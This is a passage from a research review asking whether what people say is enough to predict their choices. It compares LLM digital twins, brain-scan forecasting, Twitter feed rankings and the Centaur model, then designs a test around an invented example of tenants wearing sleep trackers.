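The twins were hardly more accurate than a model given no information about the people it was imitating. They were better at ranking people, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.2. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, their answers varied less than people's did, as if each twin had stayed too close to a typical person.

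Much of the contrast with the interview study comes from what the researchers correlated. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues took one person at a time and correlated across questions, whereas they took one question at a time and correlated across people. Write person i's answer to question q as

y(i, q) = m(q) + d(i, q),

where m(q) is the average answer to that question and d(i, q) is how far this person departs from it. Now imagine a model that predicts m(q) for everybody. If the averages vary from question to question as much as a person's departures do, and the two are unrelated, the model's predictions will correlate with each person's answers at 1/√2, or about 0.71. Yet across people it has no predictive value at all, because it gives everyone the same answer. The correlation of 0.66 on the economic games is of the first kind, so a model could earn much of it by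 knowing which games make most people generous.

Both measures are useful. The brother booking dinner has to rank restaurants for one sister, and if her tastes are ordinary, he can do well by knowing what most people like. But he would then choose the same restaurant for any sister. Only a comparison across people shows whether he has learned anything from this sister's words, as the sufficiency claim requires when it is about individuals. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) likewise separates twins' accuracy about group averages from the signal they carry about individuals, and treats that signal as the limit on how far twins can make up for missing human answers.

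The questions also differed, since earlier tests used well-known surveys and experiments that may have been in the models' training data. Peng and colleagues found that twins showed a strong default effect, a tendency to keep the preselected option, in a famous experiment but not in a new one. They also didn't adjust their figure of 0.2 for people's own inconsistency. A better model alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the highest correlation they got from any model or setting, including Gemini 3 Pro, was 0.23.

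More detailed verbal information may help more. In the later version of their paper, Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 both the interview and the person's survey answers, leaving out duplicated questions. Its answers then matched the real person's on 73% of survey questions and those of a simulation of nobody in particular on 64%. With demographic facts alone, its answers had matched the simulation's more often than the person's. But the test was again a survey, and the researchers acknowledge that survey answers may predict attitudes well because surveys are designed to measure attitudes.

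Twins' failures are weak evidence that words leave something out. The model may have had the relevant answer among the 500 and failed to use it, and Peng and colleagues had no brain scans or shopping records to show that other data would have done better. Two of their findings still bear on the tolerance version of the claim. Twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, so an average score can hide larger errors for some groups. They also tracked people's answers less well when one answer sounded more respectable than the others, and tended to give the respectable one.

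### Thirty-one smokers and a telephone line

The best-known case in which other data improved on what people said involves ads for a telephone line that helps Americans stop smoking. In *From Neural Responses to Population Behavior*, Falk, Berkman and Lieberman (2012) scanned the brains of heavy smokers who wanted to quit as they watched ads from three campaigns. The smokers then judged how effective the ads would be. The researchers compared the brain activity and the judgments with the rise in calls to the line in the month after each campaign began.

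University of Oregon's *A few individual brains may predict the behaviors of larger populations* (2012) reports that the 31 smokers rated campaign B best, then A, then C, which they found annoying. Industry experts also disliked C. But C produced the strongest response in the medial prefrontal cortex, which earlier studies had linked to persuasion, followed by B and then A. Calls also rose most for C, then B, then A, with increases of between 2.8 and 32 times.

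Falk and colleagues asked the smokers to rank the ads by effectiveness, rank them by preference, and rate them on ten statements such as "This ad motivates me to quit". The three sets of answers correlated at 0.93 or more, so the smokers' opinions didn't depend on the wording of one question. Activity in other brain regions, such as those that handle vision and movement, didn't predict the right order of the campaigns either.

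However, three campaigns can be ranked in only six ways, so a measure unrelated to the calls would rank them correctly one time in six. Each part of the country saw only one campaign, and differences between places may have influenced the calls. The smokers also had to guess what would work on strangers, which is harder than saying what they wanted for themselves. They had already said that they wanted to quit, and the scans helped to identify which ad would get people like them to call.

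A larger follow-up, *Functional brain imaging predicts public health campaign success*, used responses to 400,000 emails with anti-smoking images. Adding brain activity to self-reports improved predictions of the responses, and the best combined model accounted for 65% of the variation. But brain activity was informative only for images that made a strong negative case against smoking, not neutral ones.

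### Forecasting a crowd and predicting a person

Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, compared the two tasks directly. Thirty people lay in a scanner and decided whether to put money towards each of 36 documentary films seeking funds on Kickstarter. One decision, picked at random, counted for real. Afterwards they rated how much they liked each project, how likely they thought it was to succeed and how it had made them feel. Weeks later, the researchers checked which films had reached their funding targets. They then repeated the study with 32 other people and 36 other projects.

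| Data used | Participants' own choices | Success on Kickstarter | Success on Kickstarter, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and other behaviour | 86.4% | 52.9% | 55.8% |
| Brain activity in selected regions | 57.8% | 59.1% | 61.1% |
| Both | 85.7% | 56.5% | 59.3% |

Words predicted the participants' own choices far better than brain data did, and adding the brain data to them brought no improvement. This is the result we would expect if the sufficiency claim were true, although people gave their ratings after choosing and may have adjusted them to match their choices. The participants' ratings and choices were almost useless for predicting success on Kickstarter, but activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that responds to the prospect of reward, predicted it slightly better than chance.

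The advantage is smaller than the paper's title implies. With 36 projects, the gap between 52.9% and 59.1% is about two films. In the second study, only 14 of the 36 projects succeeded, so predicting failure every time would have been 61.1% accurate, as accurate as the forecasts from brain activity. The researchers describe balancing successes and failures for individual choices but not for the Kickstarter forecasts.

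Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, explain how brain data could forecast a crowd and still say little about a person. They split the value U of option o to person i into two parts:

U(i, o) = V(a, o) + V(i, o).

A choice depends on both V(a, o), a quick emotional response that most people share, and V(i, o), which comes from each person's own concerns and circumstances. When only 30 people are scanned, their individual concerns don't average out, and those concerns may also differ from the public's if, for example, most of the participants are students. The researchers think activity in the nucleus accumbens mainly reflects V(a, o).

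To test this, they used the earlier brain data and new choices from 2,956 people online. The laboratory group's choices accounted for 10% of the variation in how popular the film projects were, brain activity for 25%, and both together for 31%. In a similar experiment with 992 people choosing videos, the figures were 0.5%, 22% and 23%. In the film study, the laboratory group's choices predicted better when the online group resembled them in age, income and similar traits, while brain activity predicted about equally well for everyone. This supports the explanation, but the researchers reused old scans, so it isn't an independent replication. They also compared brain activity with what people chose, but not with what people said.

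Dmochowski, Bezdek and colleagues (2014), in *Audience preferences are predicted by temporal reliability of neural processing*, had found a similar pattern with EEG. The more alike viewers' brain signals were during a piece of television, the more the wider audience liked it. The signals predicted the wider audience's ratings more accurately than they predicted the ratings of the viewers wearing the electrodes.

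Small samples are a problem throughout this work. In *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data*, a brain signal correlated at 0.66 with the money entrepreneurs raised, compared with 0.46 for viewers' stated predictions. The reported significance levels imply that the study covered only about 14 pitches, far too few to tell the two correlations apart. Findings also conflict on which brain region predicts group behaviour. Falk and colleagues based their forecast on activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, but in both of Genevsky's papers activity there did not predict the crowd's behaviour.

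The largest test so far, *Brain activity explains message effectiveness*, pooled 16 brain-scan studies with 572 participants and 739 messages, from health campaigns to commercial advertising. Brain activity still helped to predict how large audiences responded after the researchers accounted for participants' own reports. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroimaging data reveals a “common currency” for effective communication*, quotes the researchers as calling the effect on large audiences small (0.22 standard deviations) and says that all 16 studies came from members of the team. So brain data probably improve forecasts of how large audiences respond somewhat beyond what self-reports provide. But these forecasts are about which messages influence people, and an ad can get someone to buy something she never cared about.

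### The feed people click on and the feed they ask for

People's behaviour can also conflict with what they say they want. Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning whether a user will reply, share or linger. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the top ten tweets from Twitter's engagement ranking for each user, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Users saw the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. They reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

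Tweets selected by the engagement ranking expressed more anger than the recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisanship and hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 each. Readers also felt angrier after reading them (by 0.27) and thought worse of their opponents (by 0.17).

Users still liked the engagement ranking's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they valued the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations less than the recent ones. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. A company that judged only by behaviour would conclude that its users were getting what they wanted, though the users would disagree about political tweets.

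Milli and colleagues then built a third feed by re-ranking each person's roughly twenty tweets according to whether she had said she wanted more like them. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, mostly because the re-ranking removed tweets from the other side, but it contained about as much hostility towards the reader's opponents as before. The researchers describe this part as exploratory, and a company with millions of tweets to choose from might find civil ones from the other side.

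The study can't show that the users' words were right and their clicks wrong, because nearly every measure of how well a feed served them came from their own answers. It does show that one kind of behaviour can mislead anyone who treats it as a record of what people value. Behaviour could still add something to words. If a man says he wants less political anger but reads every furious post to the end, a designer who knows both facts may help him more than one who knows only what he said, for instance by making those posts harder to reach.

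Companies also have a practical reason to keep using clicks, because users seldom say what they want to see. Milli and colleagues mention a method that relies on engagement only where it predicts users' stated preferences. The method treats what users say as the standard and uses behaviour as a substitute because it is easier to collect.

### Ten million choices written out as text

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices. They wrote out each experiment in English, including the instructions, what the participant saw and which option she picked. They then trained Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices, and called the resulting model Centaur.

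The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, ordinary Llama 0.58, and the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 0.64, while Llama gave it about 0.56 and the specialised models about 0.57.

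Centaur also did well on experiments it hadn't seen. One changed the story around a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets. Another added a third option to a two-option gambling task, where Centaur scored 0.42, ordinary Llama 0.62 and the specialised model 0.98 (lower is better). Centaur also beat ordinary Llama at predicting people's answers to logic problems, which the researchers had excluded from its training.

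Centaur is evidence that non-linguistic data helps predict behaviour, even though it received that data as text. As the first section explained, choices typed out in English are still non-linguistic data. Llama had already learned from an enormous amount of ordinary text, yet training it on records of choices improved its predictions in every experiment. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the format. Both models could also see a participant's earlier choices in the same experiment, so neither was predicting from words alone.

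Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of the mind, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical objections to that view. The sufficiency claim doesn't depend on who is right, because a model can predict choices without choosing as people do. A bigger limitation is that many of the experiments concern memory, learning or gambling for points, where everyone is trying to do well at the same task. They show more about how people pursue a goal they have been given than about which goals they would pick.

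Centaur's skill has not so far carried over to telling people apart. When Peng and colleagues ran their digital twins on Centaur instead of GPT-4.1, the twins performed worse. The researchers suggest that the cause may be the older Llama model underlying Centaur or the format of their questions. They also note that models like Centaur learn from large numbers of people in separate experiments, and propose combining these models with data that follow the same people across studies.

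## How to test the claim and what data that takes

Park and colleagues had two hours of conversation with each participant, but no brain scans, shopping records or video to compare with it. The brain-scan studies asked people for only a few ratings or choices. A fair test needs rich verbal and non-verbal data from the same people, and an outcome that doesn't favour either.

### Planning the study

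Researchers could build the test in this order.

1. Choose the version of the claim. To test the existing-text version, they may use only what people have already written. For the expressibility version, interviewers must be free to ask anything. For the tolerance version, the researchers must say in advance how many extra mistakes they would accept.
2. Choose a criterion that is not itself a verbal report. It could be a choice that costs money or effort, whether someone stays with a choice after living with it, or what she picks again after trying both options.
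3. Collect the linguistic data first, and plenty of it. If people have already seen a sleep tracker's scores, they may repeat them in the interview, and their words will contain information that came from the tracker.
4. Collect the non-linguistic data before people make the choice that serves as the criterion.
5. Train one predictor on the words and another on the words plus the other data. Compare them on people neither has seen.
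6. Measure how consistently people choose, and scale the scores by the noise ceiling.
7. If the other data helped, ask more questions to see whether words can close the gap.

Non-linguistic data can include signs of a choice that a person is already making. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, tracked the eyes of 30 people as they made 1,800 choices between pairs of images. In the final second before a choice, people's eyes move towards the image they are about to pick, so the image they looked at last predicted their choice 76% of the time. Other gaze measures, without the last glance, predicted it 68% of the time. A study that included the last glance would overstate how much gaze reveals about a preference before someone acts on it.

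Another study shows why the words have to be the person's own. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 online workers as they read chatbots' answers. A model given only the text predicted which of two answers a worker preferred 55% of the time, and adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. But the text contained only the worker's question and the chatbots' answers, with nothing from the worker about her tastes. The predictions were also checked against the preference she stated. The 64% is probably too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements from all their data, including the cases on which they later tested the model.

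A simple check is to replace the person's non-linguistic data with somebody else's. If the second predictor still predicts the person's choice just as well, it was learning nothing about them from their own data.

### A hundred tenants

In an invented example, 100 people view two flats with the same rent, and all say they prefer flat A. They move into it and wear sleep trackers for the first week. After a month, they can move to flat B for free, so that nobody stays just to avoid paying for a van. Seventy stay and 30 leave.

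The tenants all said the same thing, so their words can't help anyone tell them apart. The best guess is that everyone will stay, which is right 70 times out of 100. The uncertainty that remains is

H(V | L) = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits.

The trackers show that 60 tenants slept well, of whom 57 stay, and that 40 slept badly, of whom 13 stay. The uncertainty within each group is

- good sleepers: −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits
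- bad sleepers: −0.325 log₂ 0.325 − 0.675 log₂ 0.675 ≈ 0.91 bits.

Weighting each group by its size gives

H(V | L, X) = 0.6 × 0.29 + 0.4 × 0.91 ≈ 0.54 bits.

The sleep records therefore add about 0.35 bits (0.881 − 0.536). With them, the best guess is that good sleepers will stay and bad sleepers will leave, which is right 57 + 27 = 84 times. If a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the gain G is 0.84 − 0.70 = 0.14.

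The records changed the guess only for the 40 bad sleepers, correcting 27 guesses and spoiling 13. If each change had been as likely to spoil a guess as to correct one, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. That is reasonable evidence, but only if the researchers decided what counted as bad sleep before they knew who had left. If they tried several definitions and kept the one that worked best, they would need to test that definition on new tenants.

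The noise ceiling depends on how consistent the tenants are. Suppose the researchers offer everyone the same choice again and 90% make the same decision as before. If all the tenants are equally consistent, each makes her usual decision with probability p, where p² + (1 − p)² = 0.9. Then p is about 0.947, so no predictor could be right much more than 95% of the time.

*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) proposes a way to use such a limit, by asking how much of the possible improvement a predictor achieves:

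completeness = (baseline error − predictor's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error).

The baseline guess, that everyone stays, is wrong 30% of the time. Guesses made with the sleep records are wrong 16% of the time, and the lowest possible error is about 5.3%. Using the records therefore removes 14 of the 24.7 percentage points of avoidable error, so completeness is about 57%.

The lowest possible error also depends on which data a predictor has. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) says that once a model has done nearly as well as its data allow, the only way to improve it is to measure something new. Predictions about the 100 tenants have reached that limit, because no model could do better with 100 identical answers. It is harder to know whether predictions from long interviews have reached it, since no two transcripts are alike and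 a better model might find something the first one missed.

### Asking how they slept

So far the comparison has been unfair to language, because the tenants gave their opinions before they had spent a night in the flat, whereas the trackers recorded what happened afterwards. An interviewer could have phoned the tenants at the end of the first week and asked how they had slept.

If the answers matched the trackers exactly, they would divide the tenants into the same two groups, and the guesses would be right 84 times without any trackers. But some people misjudge their sleep or don't want to complain. Suppose ten of the 40 bad sleepers say they slept well.

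| Tenant's answer | Tracker | Tenants | Stay | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slept well | Slept well | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Slept well | Slept badly | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Slept badly | Slept badly | 30 | 9 | 21 |

Of the 70 tenants who say they slept well, 61 stay, and of the 30 who say they slept badly, 21 leave. Guesses based on words alone are now right 82 times out of 100, with 0.65 bits of uncertainty remaining. Adding the trackers raises correct guesses to 84 and lowers the uncertainty to 0.53 bits. Asking one question recovered 12 of the 14 extra correct guesses and about two-thirds of the extra information. If the researchers had allowed words alone up to five more mistakes per hundred than words plus trackers, words would have failed the test before the phone call and passed it afterwards.

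This result would weaken the existing-text version of the claim but not the expressibility version. The trackers might still have been essential, because they may have prompted the question about sleep. The researchers should then test the question on new tenants, because they chose it knowing what had mattered to the first hundred.

Longer conversations won't necessarily include the right question. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) found that interviews generally improved predictions of how consumers would respond to marketing, compared with demographic facts alone. But it found no evidence that richer interviews led by an AI predicted responses better than interviews with fixed questions.

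A crude question can also make other data look more useful than they are. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) illustrate this in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. On hot days, more people buy ice cream and more people drown in swimming pools, so the two are correlated even though neither causes the other. In simulated data for 120 days, the correlation was 0.49. It disappeared when they accounted for the recorded temperature. But when they used people's rough ratings of the heat instead, a correlation of 0.33 remained, so ice cream sales wrongly appeared to help predict drownings. This kind of false result appeared in 92% of 10,000 simulations.

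Larger samples make the problem worse, because they make even a small false effect look certain. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios, with 30,000 people and unreliable measures, a useless predictor seemed to add something 76% of the time, rather than the 5% that researchers normally accept. They note that this error could affect claims that brain activity predicts people's purchases or quitting smoking beyond what their own reports predict. They recommend statistical methods that estimate how unreliable each measure is. A study of tenants should therefore ask about sleep in several ways and on several days, rather than treat a single tick-box as everything people could say.

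### Which other data to collect

Sleep records suit a test about flats, but other choices may depend on things a tracker can't detect.

| Data | What they could reveal | Cost | Confounds | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices | Preferences that people misjudge or don't mention | Low if a shop or app already keeps a log | Habit, price, what was on offer | Purchases can reveal illness, religion or debt |
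| Movement and gaze | What people notice, avoid or hesitate over | Low for a computer mouse, high for months of video | Screen layout, looking at something already chosen | Shows homes, routines and bystanders |
| Face and voice | Feelings that people hide or overlook | Low to record, higher to analyse | Politeness, culture, tiredness | Hard to make anonymous |
| Physiology | Stress, arousal, poor sleep | Moderate | Exercise, coffee, illness | Reveals health problems |
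| Brain activity | Responses that people can't report | Very high | Head movement, drowsiness, stray thoughts | May reveal disease, or more as methods improve |
| Records from people with little language | Wishes that an interview would miss | High, because skilled staff must collect them | Carers' interpretations, few options to choose from | Some people can't give consent |

Repeated choices are probably the best place to start, because they are cheap to collect and closest to the decisions researchers want to predict. But protecting privacy can remove some of the data researchers need. For *OPeRA*, a dataset of online shopping, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) recorded what people did on Amazon but not the checkout page, which contains payment details, so they had to infer purchases from clicks on buttons such as "buy now".

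Video can capture words along with much else. For *NextMe-800* (2026), one volunteer wore camera glasses for much of the day over four months. The glasses produced 8.5 terabytes of data, in which the text on the volunteer's phone and laptop is legible. If adding this video improved a predictor, the improvement might come from the volunteer's messages rather than from anything beyond language. To rule this out, researchers would have to blur the screens and remove the speech, or add the on-screen text and speech to the linguistic data. *EgoPrivacy* (2025) studies the further risk that first-person video reveals the wearer's identity or demographic group, even though the camera points away from the wearer's face.

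Sound recordings also mix words with other information. *Bridging acute and chronic stress effects on inflammation* describes a planned study in which participants record a two-minute spoken diary each evening about the day's emotional highs and lows. The researchers intend to analyse both the words and the tone of voice, so they could compare a transcript alone with a transcript plus the sound. *Links between self-monitoring data collected through smartphones and smartwatches* describes a planned study of depression that will use daily 30-second recordings only for features such as pitch. Leaving what people say unanalysed protects their privacy but rules out this comparison.

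Physiological records are hard to interpret without words. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (Harry, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2026) describes a student whose ring records poor recovery overnight. The ring can't show whether she is behind on an essay, grieving for a friendship or fighting a cold. The link between physiology and feeling may also vary from day to day. *The Moderating Effect of Atypical Events* examines whether unusual events change the relationship between heart rate and stress in 57 hospital doctors.

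Brain scans are the most expensive option, especially for predicting differences between individuals. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025) report in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* that reliable studies of this kind typically need thousands of people. They found that 30-minute scans were the most cost-effective on average. In one scenario, they assumed that scanning costs $500 per hour and that recruitment and other tests cost $500 per participant, so a study of 1,000 people with 30-minute scans would cost $750,000. When they predicted mental ability scores from 14-minute scans of 200 people, the correlation with the real scores was 0.33. Increasing the sample to 700 people raised it to 0.45, while scanning the original 200 for 58 minutes raised it only to 0.40.

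Forecasting a group's choices takes far fewer scans. Genevsky and colleagues estimated that 20 to 25 people were enough for their forecasts, but those forecasts can't show what one tenant wants. What people think about in the scanner can also affect the results, according to *In-scanner thoughts contribute to resting-state functional connectivity*, which used scans of people who afterwards reported their thoughts.

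People with little language provide little linguistic data, so other data are likely to help. Finding that they do would show how to serve those people, but not whether language is enough for someone who can answer questions. For people with little language, gaze may be a useful sign of interest. In *Gaze-Informed Proactive AI Assistance for Children's Picture Exploration* (2026), 15 of 22 children preferred an assistant that responded to where they were looking, and so did 15 of 16 parents, mostly because it better reflected the child's interests. The remaining parent was worried about privacy. But these children could talk, so researchers would have to repeat the study with people who can't.

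### Datasets from 2025 and 2026

Many studies already combine sensors with self-reports, but most collect very little language. In *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) list eleven datasets about emotions in daily life. Most used rating scales or short questionnaires, and they describe only one as including an open-ended question. They note that researchers often use self-reports as the correct answer when they train models on sensor data, so the standard for judging those models is verbal. In their one-week trial, 33 people could choose between scales, written reflections and a conversation with an AI.

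Some data are measurements written as text. *TimeCap* (2026) reports that datasets from wearable devices already cover more than 100,000 people but still have little accompanying text, and it offers software that writes captions for the readings. Such captions count as non-linguistic data, like the thermometer log in the first section.

A few recent datasets come closer to what the test needs. Baigutanova, Park and colleagues (2025) gave people smartwatches and asked them to keep sleep diaries for *A continuous real-world dataset comprising wearable-based heart rate variability alongside sleep diaries*. For *egoEMOTION*, Jammot, Braun and colleagues (2025) recorded people through camera glasses during everyday activities and tasks designed to provoke emotions. *CAST-Phys* (2025) combines videos of people's faces with recordings of their pulse, breathing and the electrical activity of their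 skin.

| Dataset | People | What they said or wrote | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 51 | Surveys, optional 20-minute interviews, 604 reasons for actions | Four weeks of online shopping |
| Baigutanova and colleagues | 49 | Daily sleep diaries, mental health questionnaires | Four weeks of smartwatch data |
| Harry and colleagues | 458 | Short answers about what concerned them most | An academic year of data from rings |
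| Jammot and colleagues | 43 | Reports of emotions and personality | Over 50 hours of video, eye tracking and pulse |
| *CAST-Phys* | 61 | Reports of emotions | Facial video, pulse, skin and breathing |
| *NextMe-800* | 1 | Whatever the microphone and camera picked up | 795 hours of video with gaze |

Participants took off their watches at night to charge them, so researchers can't use the watches to check the sleep diaries, which might otherwise suit the example of the tenants. The students in the study by Harry and colleagues answered an open question every two weeks, but half their answers were three words or shorter, such as "upcoming test". If the rings predicted something that those answers didn't, it would mainly show that the answers were too short.

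*OPeRA* is the most promising of these datasets because it combines interviews, reasons and real choices. Its main weakness is that it doesn't record what shoppers do after they click. Researchers could extend it by interviewing everyone for two hours, as Park and colleagues did, then checking whether people kept, returned or reordered what they bought. They would also need a group of shoppers who never saw the pop-up questions about their reasons, since explaining a choice can change it.

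### What would count for and against the claim

The clearest evidence against the sufficiency claim would be that adding other data improves predictions by more than the tolerance, including for new people, even after interviewers have asked about whatever those data revealed. The improvement should also appear with more than one criterion. If past behaviour predicts who stays in a flat but not which flat people choose again after trying both, it may reflect reluctance to move.

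Evidence for the claim is harder to get, because data can fail to improve a prediction for many reasons. The other data must at least predict the choice when used alone, or they had no information to add. The study must also be large and precise enough to rule out any gain above the tolerance.

Yuan, Kaur and colleagues (2025) came close to running such a test in *Multimodal Sensing and Modeling of Endocrine Therapy Adherence in Breast Cancer Survivors*. They followed 20 people for six months and predicted whether each would take a daily pill that helps prevent the cancer from returning. They checked the predictions against a record of when participants opened the bottle, and tested each prediction on someone whose data they had left out of training. The score was balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to days with and without the pill, so always giving the same answer scores 0.50.

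| Data | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers to regular questions | 0.64 |
| Fitbit | 0.62 |
| Answers and Fitbit | 0.65 |
| Earlier bottle openings | 0.73 |
| Answers and earlier bottle openings | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.83 |

The Fitbit data had some predictive value alone but added almost none beyond people's answers, as we would expect if the sufficiency claim were true. Adding earlier bottle openings raised the score from 0.64 to 0.73. That counts against the claim if the aim is to predict behaviour, but earlier openings, like past purchases, may reflect habit more than what people care about.

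Twenty people are also too few to establish that Fitbit data adds nothing. If researchers repeated the study of the flats many times with only 20 tenants each time, the sleep records would still add an average of 14 correct guesses per hundred. But about one study in five would find no improvement, even if the researchers already knew the right rule for using the records.

Poor measurement can hide the gain in a large study too. A cheap tracker might put a fifth of the good sleepers and a fifth of the bad sleepers in the wrong group, at random. It would then label 44 people as bad sleepers, of whom about 22 leave, so guessing that all 44 will leave is no better than guessing that they will all stay. Correct guesses would fall from 84 to about 70, the same as with words alone, and a bigger sample wouldn't change that. The researchers might conclude that sleep didn't matter, when a better tracker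 would have shown that it did. They could catch this mistake by also measuring uncertainty, which even the cheap tracker reduces from 0.88 to 0.77 bits.

A convincing null result would apply only to the data and decisions studied. If good sleep trackers added nothing to thorough interviews about flats, video still might, and the same interviews might poorly predict whether a tenant would enjoy living with a flatmate.
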